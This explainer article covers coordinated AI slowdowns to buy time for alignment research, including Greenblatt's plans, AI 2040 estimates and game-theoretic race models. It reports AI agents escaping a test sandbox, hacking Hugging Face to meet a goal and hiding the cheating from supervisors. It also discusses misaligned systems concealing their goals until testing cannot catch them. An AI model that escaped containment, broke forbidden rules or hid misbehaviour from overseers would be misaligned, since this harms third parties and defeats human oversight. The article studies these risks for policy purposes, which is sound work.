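# Coordinated AI slowdowns to buy time for alignment research

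## Alignment, the race to build stronger AI, and what slowing it means

A coordinated AI slowdown is an agreement among companies or governments to build more capable AI systems more slowly than they could. Some reasons for slowing are fears about unemployment and biological weapons. Another is to allow more time for alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it could get away with not doing so. Some researchers expect alignment to be easy, and some think no realistic effort will solve it. Others think people can probably solve it, but only with more years of research than a race between AI developers would leave. Many in this last group want developers to slow down together as AI nears dangerous levels of capability. Some want a stop at roughly human-level AI, meaning AI about as capable as top human experts, so that these systems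 can do much of the alignment research.

### Alignment and loss of control

Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on a mathematical objective, rather than by writing rules for its behaviour. That objective usually captures only part of what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts, gives the example of training a model to predict the next word in a text when the real aim is a product that gives accurate and helpful information. These aims only partly overlap. Chatbots, for instance, often give answers that match a user's stated views at the expense of the facts. The review concluded that researchers could not yet reliably train AI systems to behave as their developers intend.

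A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) in a closed environment. According to OpenAI's account in FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026), an agent escaped the environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to meet its testing goal. More than a thousand agents took part, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They were looking for answers to their assignment, and they tried to hide the cheating while acknowledging to one another that it broke their supervisors' instructions. The agents were skilled and understood the rules, but they pursued a high score by means their developers had forbidden.

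OpenAI could still respond by tightening its safeguards and pausing training of its own models, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts. In a loss of control, by contrast, AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a survey of arguments about how this could happen, identifies deception, programming and long-term planning as abilities that would help a misaligned system evade control. The survey includes researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2022 argument that the most straightforward way of building advanced AI probably leads to loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures.

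The worry is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task by a wide margin. People can study a weak system's failures and fix them, but they might not get a second attempt after building a misaligned superintelligence, so the alignment methods have to work beforehand. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues in a 2026 essay that people need enough time for safety work at each stage of AI development to make sure that the next stage's systems will not destroy humanity. Carlsmith thinks this is true even if AI systems do most of the alignment work, since they also need time to do it.

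### How AI improves, and why the pace could jump

AI developers improve their systems in two main ways. They use more compute, which means the specialised chips that train and run AI and the processing those chips do. They also make algorithmic progress, finding better methods and data that yield the same capability from less compute. These gains multiply, so a developer that triples its compute in a year and also finds methods that need a third as much compute for the same result gets the equivalent of a ninefold increase in compute with the old methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and that at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. It also notes that competition makes companies trade off time spent reducing risk against faster releases.

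One common measure of AI progress is the length of task an AI system can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives figures for the company's Claude models on software tasks. In March 2024, the best Claude model could complete tasks of about four minutes. A year later the figure was an hour and a half, and a year after that it was 12 hours, so over the last year it doubled every four months.

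Until recently, human researchers did nearly all the work behind such gains, but AI systems now do a growing share of it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase. The typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, although the company warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. In a standard Anthropic test, a model must make a small AI training program run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

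Deciding what to try next was still harder for the models. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its best model for the next step. A second model, which was shown how each session ended, rated the AI's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. For another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the suggestions of AI models better only about 20 percent of the time.

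If AI systems take over the rest of the work, the result could be an intelligence explosion, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Software is the more likely route in the near term, because a developer can use a better model to work on the next one almost immediately, while better chips require years of factory building.

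How much AI could speed up AI development depends on the steps that stay slow. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, progress only about doubles. If AI does 90 percent of the work at that speed, progress is about nine times faster, and a year of progress takes less than six weeks. Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. If AI systems eventually do every step, the limit becomes the compute available for experiments. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent.

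If a year of capability progress happens in six weeks, alignment researchers have six weeks instead of a year to prepare for the resulting systems, unless AI speeds up their work by as much.

### Slowdown, pause and halt

Picture a graph with time along the bottom and AI capability up the side. At the default pace the line climbs, and during an intelligence explosion it turns steeply upward. People who want to hold it down have three different shapes in mind:

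- In a **slowdown** the line keeps rising, at a gentler slope.
- In a **pause** the line rises to a chosen level, runs flat for a time and then climbs again.
- In a **halt** the line also runs flat, but nobody has marked the date at which it resumes. Developers may build stronger AI only once the people in charge of the halt judge it safe.

Suppose AI would by default go from roughly human level to superintelligence in one year. Slowing progress to a tenth of that pace would stretch the transition to ten years, giving researchers nine extra. Pausing for nine years at human level and then resuming at full speed would give them the same extra time. During the slowdown, researchers could examine a series of slightly stronger systems and might catch new kinds of failure while these were still small. A pause would be less dangerous while it lasted, but researchers could study only human-level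 systems before all the stronger ones arrived within a single year. AI 2040, a plan from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, uses similar figures. It aims to delay superintelligence to 2040 and spread the final development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look*.

Carlsmith calls all such measures "capability restraint" and thinks picturing a single pause is misleading. He prefers a series of gates, where developers must meet safety standards before each new level of capability. On the graph, this looks like a staircase, with longer steps where the safety work is harder.

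The graph shows AI capability, which can keep rising even when compute is limited. If researchers keep finding better methods during a freeze on new chips, the same chips will support stronger AI each year.

### From an essay to a bill in Congress

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022) that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it. She used "slowing" to include lower funding, a shift toward safer kinds of research, and a stop to some kinds of work until people could be confident of its safety. She listed the usual objections: that careful countries and companies would slow down while reckless ones went ahead, that worldwide coordination looked impossible, and that a campaign would antagonise the AI researchers whose goodwill the safety community wanted.

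Grace answered that societies often hold back valuable technologies. Her examples include human cloning and the strep A vaccine. The US drug regulator banned human trials of the vaccine from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. She also objected to the habit of treating any delay that cannot last forever as worthless. She had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, though she thought the first guess should be "a strong 'probably'". One argument she recorded against slowing early has since become a separate proposal. If safety work is most useful just before dangerous AI arrives, it may be best to get as close to that point as possible, then stop and do the work.

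Three months later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) brought the idea to a wide public. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by all the key actors, with a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. More than 30,000 people signed, but no pause followed. Six months after the letter, its organiser, Max Tegmark, who had not expected it to stop companies, told The Guardian (2023) that they were in a "race to the bottom". In 2025 the institute published another statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public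 support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.

In 2026 the idea of slowing AI entered mainstream politics, while leading AI companies and over a thousand of their employees began asking for ways to slow down together. In March Senator Bernie Sanders drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would ban building new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. By July the push for such a moratorium was "going mainstream" among House Democrats, according to *AI & Tech Brief* (Guggenheim, 2026). In September Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios.

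Sanders and Representative Greg Casar then sponsored a bill, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that combines a pause with a permanent ban. Work on advanced AI would stop until a new federal regulator had rules in place, and anyone who broke the prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. This definition is much broader than the usual one. It includes roughly human-level AI, so the bill would outlaw the systems that other advocates of slowing want to use for alignment research.

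### The argument in five premises

The case for slowing down together to finish alignment needs each of these premises:

1. **At the default pace, alignment will not be ready when superintelligence arrives.** This is false if alignment is easy, or if AI progress stalls on its own. See section 2.
2. **More time would lower the risk substantially.** Someone who thinks alignment hopeless will reject this premise, and may prefer a halt. See section 2.
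3. **Rivals can agree to slow.** Section 3 deals with when they would, and sections 4 and 6 with what they might sign. An agreement also has to last, which is the subject of sections 8 and 9.
4. **People can turn the time into the right research.** Much depends on whether AI systems can do alignment work that humans can trust. See sections 5 and 7, and section 10 for the objection that a pause near human level comes too late and ends too soon.
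5. **The gain exceeds the cost of delay.** Delay postpones whatever good safe superintelligence would do, and a badly designed slowdown could raise the risk. See section 11.

Most of these are questions of degree, and shortfalls compound. If governments sign a ten-year slowdown that collapses after three years, and only half of the research done in those years is relevant to alignment, they gain a year and a half of useful work.

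## What an extra year of research is worth if alignment is moderately hard

The first two premises, that alignment will not be ready by default and that more time would help, are both claims about how the chance of solving alignment changes with the years available for research. Solving it means having methods that work on superintelligence before anyone builds one, and the years start when AI comes near dangerous capability. This relationship can be drawn as a curve, with years along the bottom and the chance of success up the side. Its shape depends on how long someone thinks the problem takes. If they think five years has a 60 percent chance of being enough, their curve is at 60 percent at year five, and a sixth year is worth however much the curve rises between years five and six.

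A slowdown helps most if alignment is moderately hard. On that view, the chance of success is well short of certain without extra time but rises steeply within a few years of added research, so a slowdown short enough that governments might keep to it could raise the chance by tens of percentage points. If alignment is easy, there is less to gain. Someone who puts the chance of success at 95 percent with no extra time can expect a slowdown to add at most 5 percentage points. If alignment is very hard, the chance starts near zero and stays there for decades, so even a ten-year slowdown achieves almost nothing by itself.

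In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), a review of the arguments over AI 2040, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the case for such a plan requires alignment to be hard enough that the world needs a slowdown, but doable enough that researchers can finish before the agreement unravels. He also grants that people who do not expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan. On their view, the world already has plenty of time, so an extra year of research would add little.

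Someone can favor a slowdown without being sure that alignment is moderately hard. Suppose they think there is a 25 percent chance that alignment is easy, a 25 percent chance that it is very hard, and a 50 percent chance that it is moderately hard. If ten extra years raise the chance of success from 20 to 90 percent in the moderate case and change nothing in the others, they raise the overall chance of success by 35 percentage points.

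### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) contains an early version of this division, with three scenarios for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic one, techniques that existed in 2023, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system more capable than themselves or choose its values, so they must not build one.

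Anthropic's intermediate scenarios covered a wide range of difficulty. At the easier end, the company expected to make a lot of progress by refining its existing training methods. At the harder end, it saw its best hope in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is doing from its internal numbers. It described a "near-pessimistic" scenario in which the world might put its efforts into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. Anthropic took no firm position on which scenario was true, but expected its own research to make the most difference in the intermediate ones.

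These scenarios describe how much effort alignment needs, but not how many years that effort would take. The evidence since then bears mainly on the optimistic end. Three more years of work on training methods did not stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, which makes it harder to believe that the techniques of 2023 were nearly enough. The break-in helps much less in judging whether a solution is three years away or thirty. Good behaviour from current models would not settle that either, because Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

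### Greenblatt's plans

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, attached numbers to the idea. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. He described five futures with progressively less political will, and so with less lead time, meaning the time a developer or coalition can spend on safety before a rival catches up. (His Plan A shares its name and its ten-year length with the AI Futures Project's plan, the subject of section 6.)

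| Plan | Who is willing to act | Lead time | How they use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, in a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Run a focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then quickly hand the task over to AI systems, perhaps by makeshift methods |
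| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Use limited compute to get safety research out of AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to build political will |

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. Spread evenly over ten years, that difference of 68 percentage points comes to nearly 7 points a year, or more than half a point a month.

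The reduction in risk is unlikely to be spread evenly over the added time, though, because each plan's lead time is several times the last. The geometric midpoints of the ranges are about 4 months for Plan C, 21 months for Plan B and 120 months for Plan A, so each step up is roughly a fivefold increase. If both steps remove the same amount of risk, a year is worth about six times as much in the step from C to B, which adds less than a year and a half, as in the step from B to A, which adds more than eight years. Someone who has very little idea how long alignment takes could easily believe that the two steps remove equal risk. If alignment is as likely to take between three and six months as between five and ten years, then every doubling of the available time is worth the same.

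The plans also differ in more than time. In Plan A the most powerful governments are trying to make AI safe, while in Plan E almost nobody is. Those governments would probably take more care each month as well as having more months, so some of the 68 points are due to that extra care. The figure is better read as the value of political will, which produces both the care and the lead time.

Greenblatt concluded that people worried about takeover should mostly work on improving the outcome under Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. He could believe this and still think a ten-year agreement would add a lot, because the value of the work depends on how likely each future is as well as on how much risk the work removes. For example, cutting the risk by 10 percentage points in a future with a 40 percent chance of happening lowers the overall risk by 4 points,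 while cutting it by 30 points in a future with a 5 percent chance lowers it by 1.5 points.

### What the authors of AI 2040 expect

One AI 2040 author has estimated the chance of a "great future" at 95 percent with a ten-year slowdown that follows the plan well, and 20 percent with no slowdown. The author's estimate is 50 percent for a crude ten-year slowdown that simply caps compute, with no exception for safety research.

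The crude slowdown therefore adds 30 points over the decade, or 3 a year, and the well-run one adds 75, or 7.5 a year. Both last equally long, so 45 of the 75 points come from how people use the time. The same author thinks five years used extremely well could reduce the risk of takeover far more than ten years used badly. If so, the graph's horizontal axis would be better measured in years of relevant research than in calendar years. Section 5 explains why a crude slowdown would produce fewer years of relevant research.

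The 95 percent also depends on events following the plan. AI 2040 puts the chance that the agreement collapses or badly degrades within ten years at about 50 percent (section 8 examines this estimate). If a collapse left the world where it would have been without any slowdown, signing the agreement would give about a 58 percent chance of a great future, halfway between 20 and 95 percent. The real figure could be higher, because researchers would keep what they had learned before the collapse, or lower, because the world would have more chips to race with by then.

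Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI 2040 team, is less hopeful than his colleague. In the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if Plan A happens. He compared it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but he thinks every alternative is worse and that loss of control is more likely than not without a slowdown. His colleague's 95 percent chance of a great future leaves only 5 percent for all other outcomes, including ones much milder than catastrophe. The two may differ partly because they make different assumptions about how well governments would carry out the plan.

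| Whose estimate | Outcome | Little or no slowdown | About ten years, well used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | AI takeover | 75% (Plan E) | 7% (Plan A) |
| An AI 2040 author | No great future | 80% | 5% |
| Kokotajlo | Loss of control without a slowdown, total catastrophe with one | More than 50% | Roughly 15% |

All three estimates imply a large benefit, but they are judgements rather than measurements, since nobody has run a ten-year AI slowdown or built a superintelligence. They are also not independent, because Mowshowitz counts Greenblatt among the people behind AI 2040. Mowshowitz also points to the group's record, including Greenblatt's second place out of 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI developments in 2025. That record is a good reason to take their views on near-term AI progress seriously, but it is weaker support for a claim about how a decade-long treaty would change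 the odds of takeover, which a one-year contest cannot test.

### A wider sample

A survey could at least show whether people outside this circle give similar estimates of how the chance of alignment success changes with years of lead time. One advocate of the AI 2040 approach wrote that he and others were attempting such a survey of the thinkers they most respected. He expected that going from no lead time to years or decades would raise the chance substantially.

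In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked 59 attendees to estimate the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median answer was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. Half of the answers lay between 14 and 50 percent, and all of them between 5 and 95 percent. Some of this spread arose because respondents disagreed about whether a future run by AI systems with human values would count as losing power.

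The organisers did not ask how a slowdown would change these numbers, but they did ask when AI would be able to do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. People who expected this sooner tended to give higher risk estimates (a correlation of −0.25), as we would expect if extra years help. But the relationship is weak, with differences over timing accounting for only about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates. It might also have another cause, such as general pessimism about AI that makes people expect both faster progress and worse results.

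Readers of the survey objected that its sample came largely from one intellectual community and left out many academic machine-learning researchers and many campaigners for a pause. One reader compared it with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the estimates ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 percent at the 95th. The two sets of figures are not exactly comparable, because extinction is a narrower outcome than disempowerment. But for someone near the bottom of that range, a slowdown could reduce the risk of extinction very little, because that risk is already close to zero.

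### Whether the first months or the later years matter most

People who agree about both ends of the curve can still disagree about its shape in between. One view is that the first months help most. A developer in a close race may skip even the safety work that its staff already know how to do. With three more months, they could run the tests, fix the failures they found and retrain the model. After that they would move on to harder problems and achieve less with each further month.

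Luisa Rodriguez, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, asked Kokotajlo why developers could not keep fixing problems as they appeared, since OpenAI would learn from the Hugging Face break-in and make a repeat less likely. Kokotajlo replied that the most dangerous failures might not appear, because a misaligned system that understood its situation could hide the misalignment until it no longer needed to. In that case, testing would not catch the problem in time to fix it.

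Kokotajlo also expects delays to add up. Developers may change the basic design of their systems several times before superintelligence, with many training runs for each design, and they may have to stop and redo some of this work. Safer methods can also take longer. He therefore thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed.

He doubts that a few months or even a year would be enough. If only humans did the research, he thinks even a decade probably would not be enough. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy, human-level AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could finish in a few years. His curve therefore stays low until such systems exist, then climbs quickly. The climb depends on whether AI systems can do the research (section 7).

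A more general reason the curve might start slowly is that alignment may consist of several problems, all of which researchers must solve. In a simple model, they have an even chance of having solved each problem with no extra time, and every two extra years halve the remaining chance of failure on each. After *t* extra years, the chance of having solved any one problem is 1 − (1/2)^(1 + *t*/2). If the problems are independent, the chance of having solved all *n* is that number raised to the power *n*.

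| Extra years | One problem | Four problems | Eight problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 65% | 17% | 3% |
| 2 | 75% | 32% | 10% |
| 4 | 88% | 59% | 34% |
| 6 | 94% | 77% | 60% |
| 10 | 98% | 94% | 88% |

With one problem, the first two years add 25 points and the next two only half as much. With eight, the first two years add about 10 points and the next two about 24. All three columns fit the moderate view because they rise to a high level within a decade, but the value of a short delay differs greatly between them. A company with a six-month lead would gain 8 points with one problem and less than 1 point with eight. If a planned ten-year slowdown collapsed after three years, the world would keep about two-thirds of the gain with one problem and about a quarter with eight.

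These results depend heavily on the assumption that the problems are independent. If researchers found a reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal workings, that discovery might solve several problems together, and the curve would look more like the one-problem column. The number of problems also depends on what counts as success. Someone who only wants to avoid an AI takeover has fewer problems to solve than someone who also wants humanity to avoid lasting moral mistakes in how it uses superintelligence. The second person should expect a slower start, even if the two agree on every technical question.

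The later years of a slowdown could also be worth more because of what people learn during it. Suppose that after several years governments understood the danger well enough to decide to keep waiting until the risk was acceptable. The last year before that decision would be worth far more than any earlier one. Others expect later years to be worth more because they want to wait for technologies that raise human intelligence, which is part of the case for a slowdown lasting decades (section 10).

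### When another year stops being worth it

Every version of the curve flattens eventually, and waiting has dangers of its own. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of AI 2040's text, argues that a longer delay lowers the risk from AI but raises the risk from things AI could protect people against, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He thinks this trade-off alone would allow a delay of decades, though not centuries, but that the danger of the agreement falling apart sets a tighter limit. He wants governments to get what they need from the agreement within a decade or two.

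The simple model illustrates how the curve's shape affects the best length for a slowdown. Suppose other dangers add one percentage point of risk for each year of waiting. Another year is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of solving alignment by more than one point. That remains true for 8 years if there is one problem to solve, 12 if there are four, and 14 if there are eight. So people who disagree widely about the value of the first six months could still want slowdowns of fairly similar length.

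They would have more trouble agreeing if waiting added more risk. At five points of added risk a year, the first year of a slowdown with eight problems to solve would not look worthwhile, because it would raise the chance of success by less than 3 points. Nine years would raise it by more than 80 points while adding about 45 points of risk. A government that judged the slowdown only by its first year would give up just before the gains began to exceed the added risk.

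## Why slowing takes coordination, and when rivals would agree to it

Extra years of alignment research help only if nobody builds superintelligence in the meantime. A developer that is ahead can ensure this by holding back, but only while its lead lasts. After that, its rivals need to slow down too. In his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith therefore distinguishes individual restraint, which one actor can practise alone, from collective restraint, in which several actors slow down because of a law, an agreement or a threat.

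### What one developer can do alone

A developer with a lead can use that time for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". This needs nobody else's consent, but the time is limited to the length of the lead, which Greenblatt estimates at two to nine months for a leading company. If every company speeds up in the hope of having a lead to use this way later, they may all reach the dangerous stage sooner and closer together.

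A developer can also drop out of the race, slowing down even though it will fall behind. Its leaders might refuse to risk destroying humanity themselves, even if they expect someone else to take that risk. Or they might hope to ease the pressure on their rivals. The developer could still publish safety research, and would have more resources for it. But the companies still racing would be as dangerous as before, and the developer would have less influence over them.

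### Why Carlsmith is more hopeful about national rules

A government can make all the companies in its territory slow down together. Carlsmith describes an arrangement in which a company that wants to take the next dangerous step must first give a neutral regulator a safety case, a detailed argument that the step is safe. The companies still compete and keep their secrets from one another, as aircraft makers do when a regulator certifies their planes. Governments already ban some kinds of research, including work on biological weapons, and Carlsmith expects that a serious national effort to enforce limits on AI would deter most violations. But he is only relatively optimistic, and remains "fairly pessimistic in a more absolute sense".

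Without such rules, companies can start a race that no government chose. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a report on role-playing games about AI development, found that companies raced especially when states gave them broad autonomy and ignored the risks.

No regulator has authority over the United States and China, but they could sign a treaty and let inspectors verify compliance, as states do for chemical weapons and nuclear material. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would delay superintelligence until developers can build it safely, and includes a staged path to the full agreement.

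Carlsmith's main worry about approvals under a treaty is that they could leak secrets. To judge an American safety case, an international body might need to know how the American system works. If some of the body's staff were Chinese, or secretly worked for China, the US government would expect leaks. Any covert project in China could then use the secrets to catch up, which would shorten the time gained by the agreement. A treaty that stopped everyone would avoid this problem, but its members would have no trusted way to decide when someone could start again. They would also have to check that nobody was cheating (section 6).

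Some strategists hope countries will restrain one another by threatening sabotage. This could arise without a treaty, but Carlsmith thinks it would be dangerously unstable because it works only until someone develops a good defence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine the US or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless data centres, though either might do so if it saw an intelligence explosion under way.

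One side could also try to get far enough ahead to set terms. In a widely read 2024 essay series on the AI race, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes that the US offer China a deal once it is clear that the US will win. Under this strategy, the US would keep racing until then.

### Carlsmith's race as a stag hunt

People who think an agreement is hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, so both defect, even though both would be better off if both cooperated.

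Carlsmith thinks the race may be closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau that Brian Skyrms retells in *The Stag Hunt*. A group of hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a passing hare. Each hunter does best to stay if he expects the others to stay, and to chase the hare otherwise. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where everyone hunts the deer and one where everyone chases hares, because in both cases no hunter can do better by changing course alone.

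In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if you build superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if neither of you rushes. To compare the choices, give a world that you lead a value of 1, a world that your rival leads a value of *v*, and extinction a value of 0. A shared world is halfway between the first two, at (1 + *v*)/2. If both sides rush, assume each is equally likely to win. Your expected results are then:

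| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2 | 0.4*v* |
| **You rush** | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.2*v* |

If your rival holds back, holding back is also better for you as long as *v* is above about 0.11, so you would choose restraint even if you thought a world led by your rival was only an eighth as good as one you led. If your rival rushes, rushing is better for any *v* up to 1. When both sides see the race this way, it is a stag hunt.

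When *v* is 0.5, the outcome is worth 0.675 to you if both sides hold back and 0.35 if both race. Rushing while your rival holds back is worth 0.5, so taking the lead would leave you 0.175 worse off than holding back too.

Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction, with *v* below 0.11, again faces a prisoner's dilemma. They would rush whatever the rival did, though they would still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. If they thought a rival's victory was much worse than extinction, with *v* below −0.8, they would prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint.

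The result also depends on how much slowing helps. Suppose alignment is so hard that mutual restraint lowers the risk only to 40 percent instead of 10. Holding back is then better than rushing only if *v* is above two-thirds. Governments have much less reason to agree to a slowdown if they doubt that researchers can use the time.

In a more hopeful version, a second reckless project adds to the danger from the first. If both sides built superintelligence, and a failure by either would be fatal, the chance of survival would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, assuming the failures were independent. Holding back would then be better even if the rival rushed, provided *v* was above one-third. If *v* was above that level for both sides, mutual restraint would be the only stable outcome.

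### How large the shared danger has to be

Other models reach the same conclusion with different assumptions. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that can each develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate. The winner gets *A* and the loser *B*, and if either country accelerates, the extra danger reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of winning falls from one-half to *x*. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting *c*. If that gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, mutual restraint is stable.

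For example, if winning is worth 100 points more than losing, and accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, the country gains 30 points on average by accelerating. Mutual restraint is stable if the shared harm from accelerating is greater than 30 points.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely catastrophe must be for pausing together to be stable. Each side's payoff is zero if neither builds superintelligence, *W* if it wins, and −*D* if there is a catastrophe. Pausing together is then stable once the chance of catastrophe is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

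These ratios are a matter of judgement. A reader of the post pointed out that a leader might value winning very highly because they expect superintelligence to stop them from ageing. If they valued winning as much as they feared catastrophe, the threshold would be 50 percent. The leaders of AI companies have given risk estimates well below that. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given figures of 10 percent or more, and whether that is enough depends on what else they care about.

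*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), by contrast, starts with a contest over economic growth in which the US and China would both gain most from cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that threaten both countries, such as misaligned AI. The models differ in how hostile the starting point is, but in all of them a large enough shared danger can make restraint worthwhile.

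### What tips both sides into racing

This assumes that the players believe in the danger. A player who thinks the risk is zero expects a value of 1 from rushing while the rival holds back, and only (1 + *v*)/2 from mutual restraint. If the rival rushes, that player still does better by rushing too. They have no reason to sign an agreement, since they think a race is just as safe and gets them the benefits sooner. The other side must then either rush or find a way to stop them.

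Two players who both fear the danger may still race if they do not trust each other. In Carlsmith's example with *v* at 0.5, holding back leaves you 0.175 better off than rushing if your rival also holds back, and 0.15 worse off if your rival rushes. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if you think the chance that your rival will hold back is above 46 percent. That threshold rises to 76 percent if *v* is 0.25 and falls to 26 percent if *v* is 0.75.

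Suppose American officials think there is a 60 percent chance that China's leaders take the danger seriously, and an 80 percent chance that they would keep an agreement if they did. That puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 48 percent, and suppose this is barely enough for the United States to hold back too. If Chinese officials know how close the American decision is, they have reason to doubt American restraint. If they therefore prepare to race, American confidence falls too low for the United States to hold back. Both countries can end up racing even though each would have held back if it had been sure of the other.

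This is why Abraham and colleagues stress common knowledge of the risks and ways to verify promises. In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty has to make the penalty for cheating outweigh the gain. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that this may be impossible when survival is at stake. In a stag hunt, the treaty mainly has to assure each side that the other is complying.

Fear of losing makes that assurance harder to provide. The commentator Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent here, because a country cannot retaliate once its rival has secretly built an aligned superintelligence. The post on the prisoner's dilemma replies that the risk threshold does not depend on how bad losing is. This is correct, but a country needs more trust in its rival when losing is worse. With a 20 percent risk of a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, the post's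 model requires 44 percent confidence that the rival will hold back if losing is as bad as winning is good. It requires 71 percent if losing is five times that bad.

Aschenbrenner expects governments to take AI safety seriously only when they also realise that military and economic dominance is at stake. That realisation would make them more afraid of the technology, but also more afraid of losing the race.

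Rivals can also misjudge each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager show in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) that an actor who overestimates a rival's technology may spend too much on capability and so raise the risk. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But in the US, a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, and President Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such statements give Chinese officials good reason to doubt that the US would hold back.

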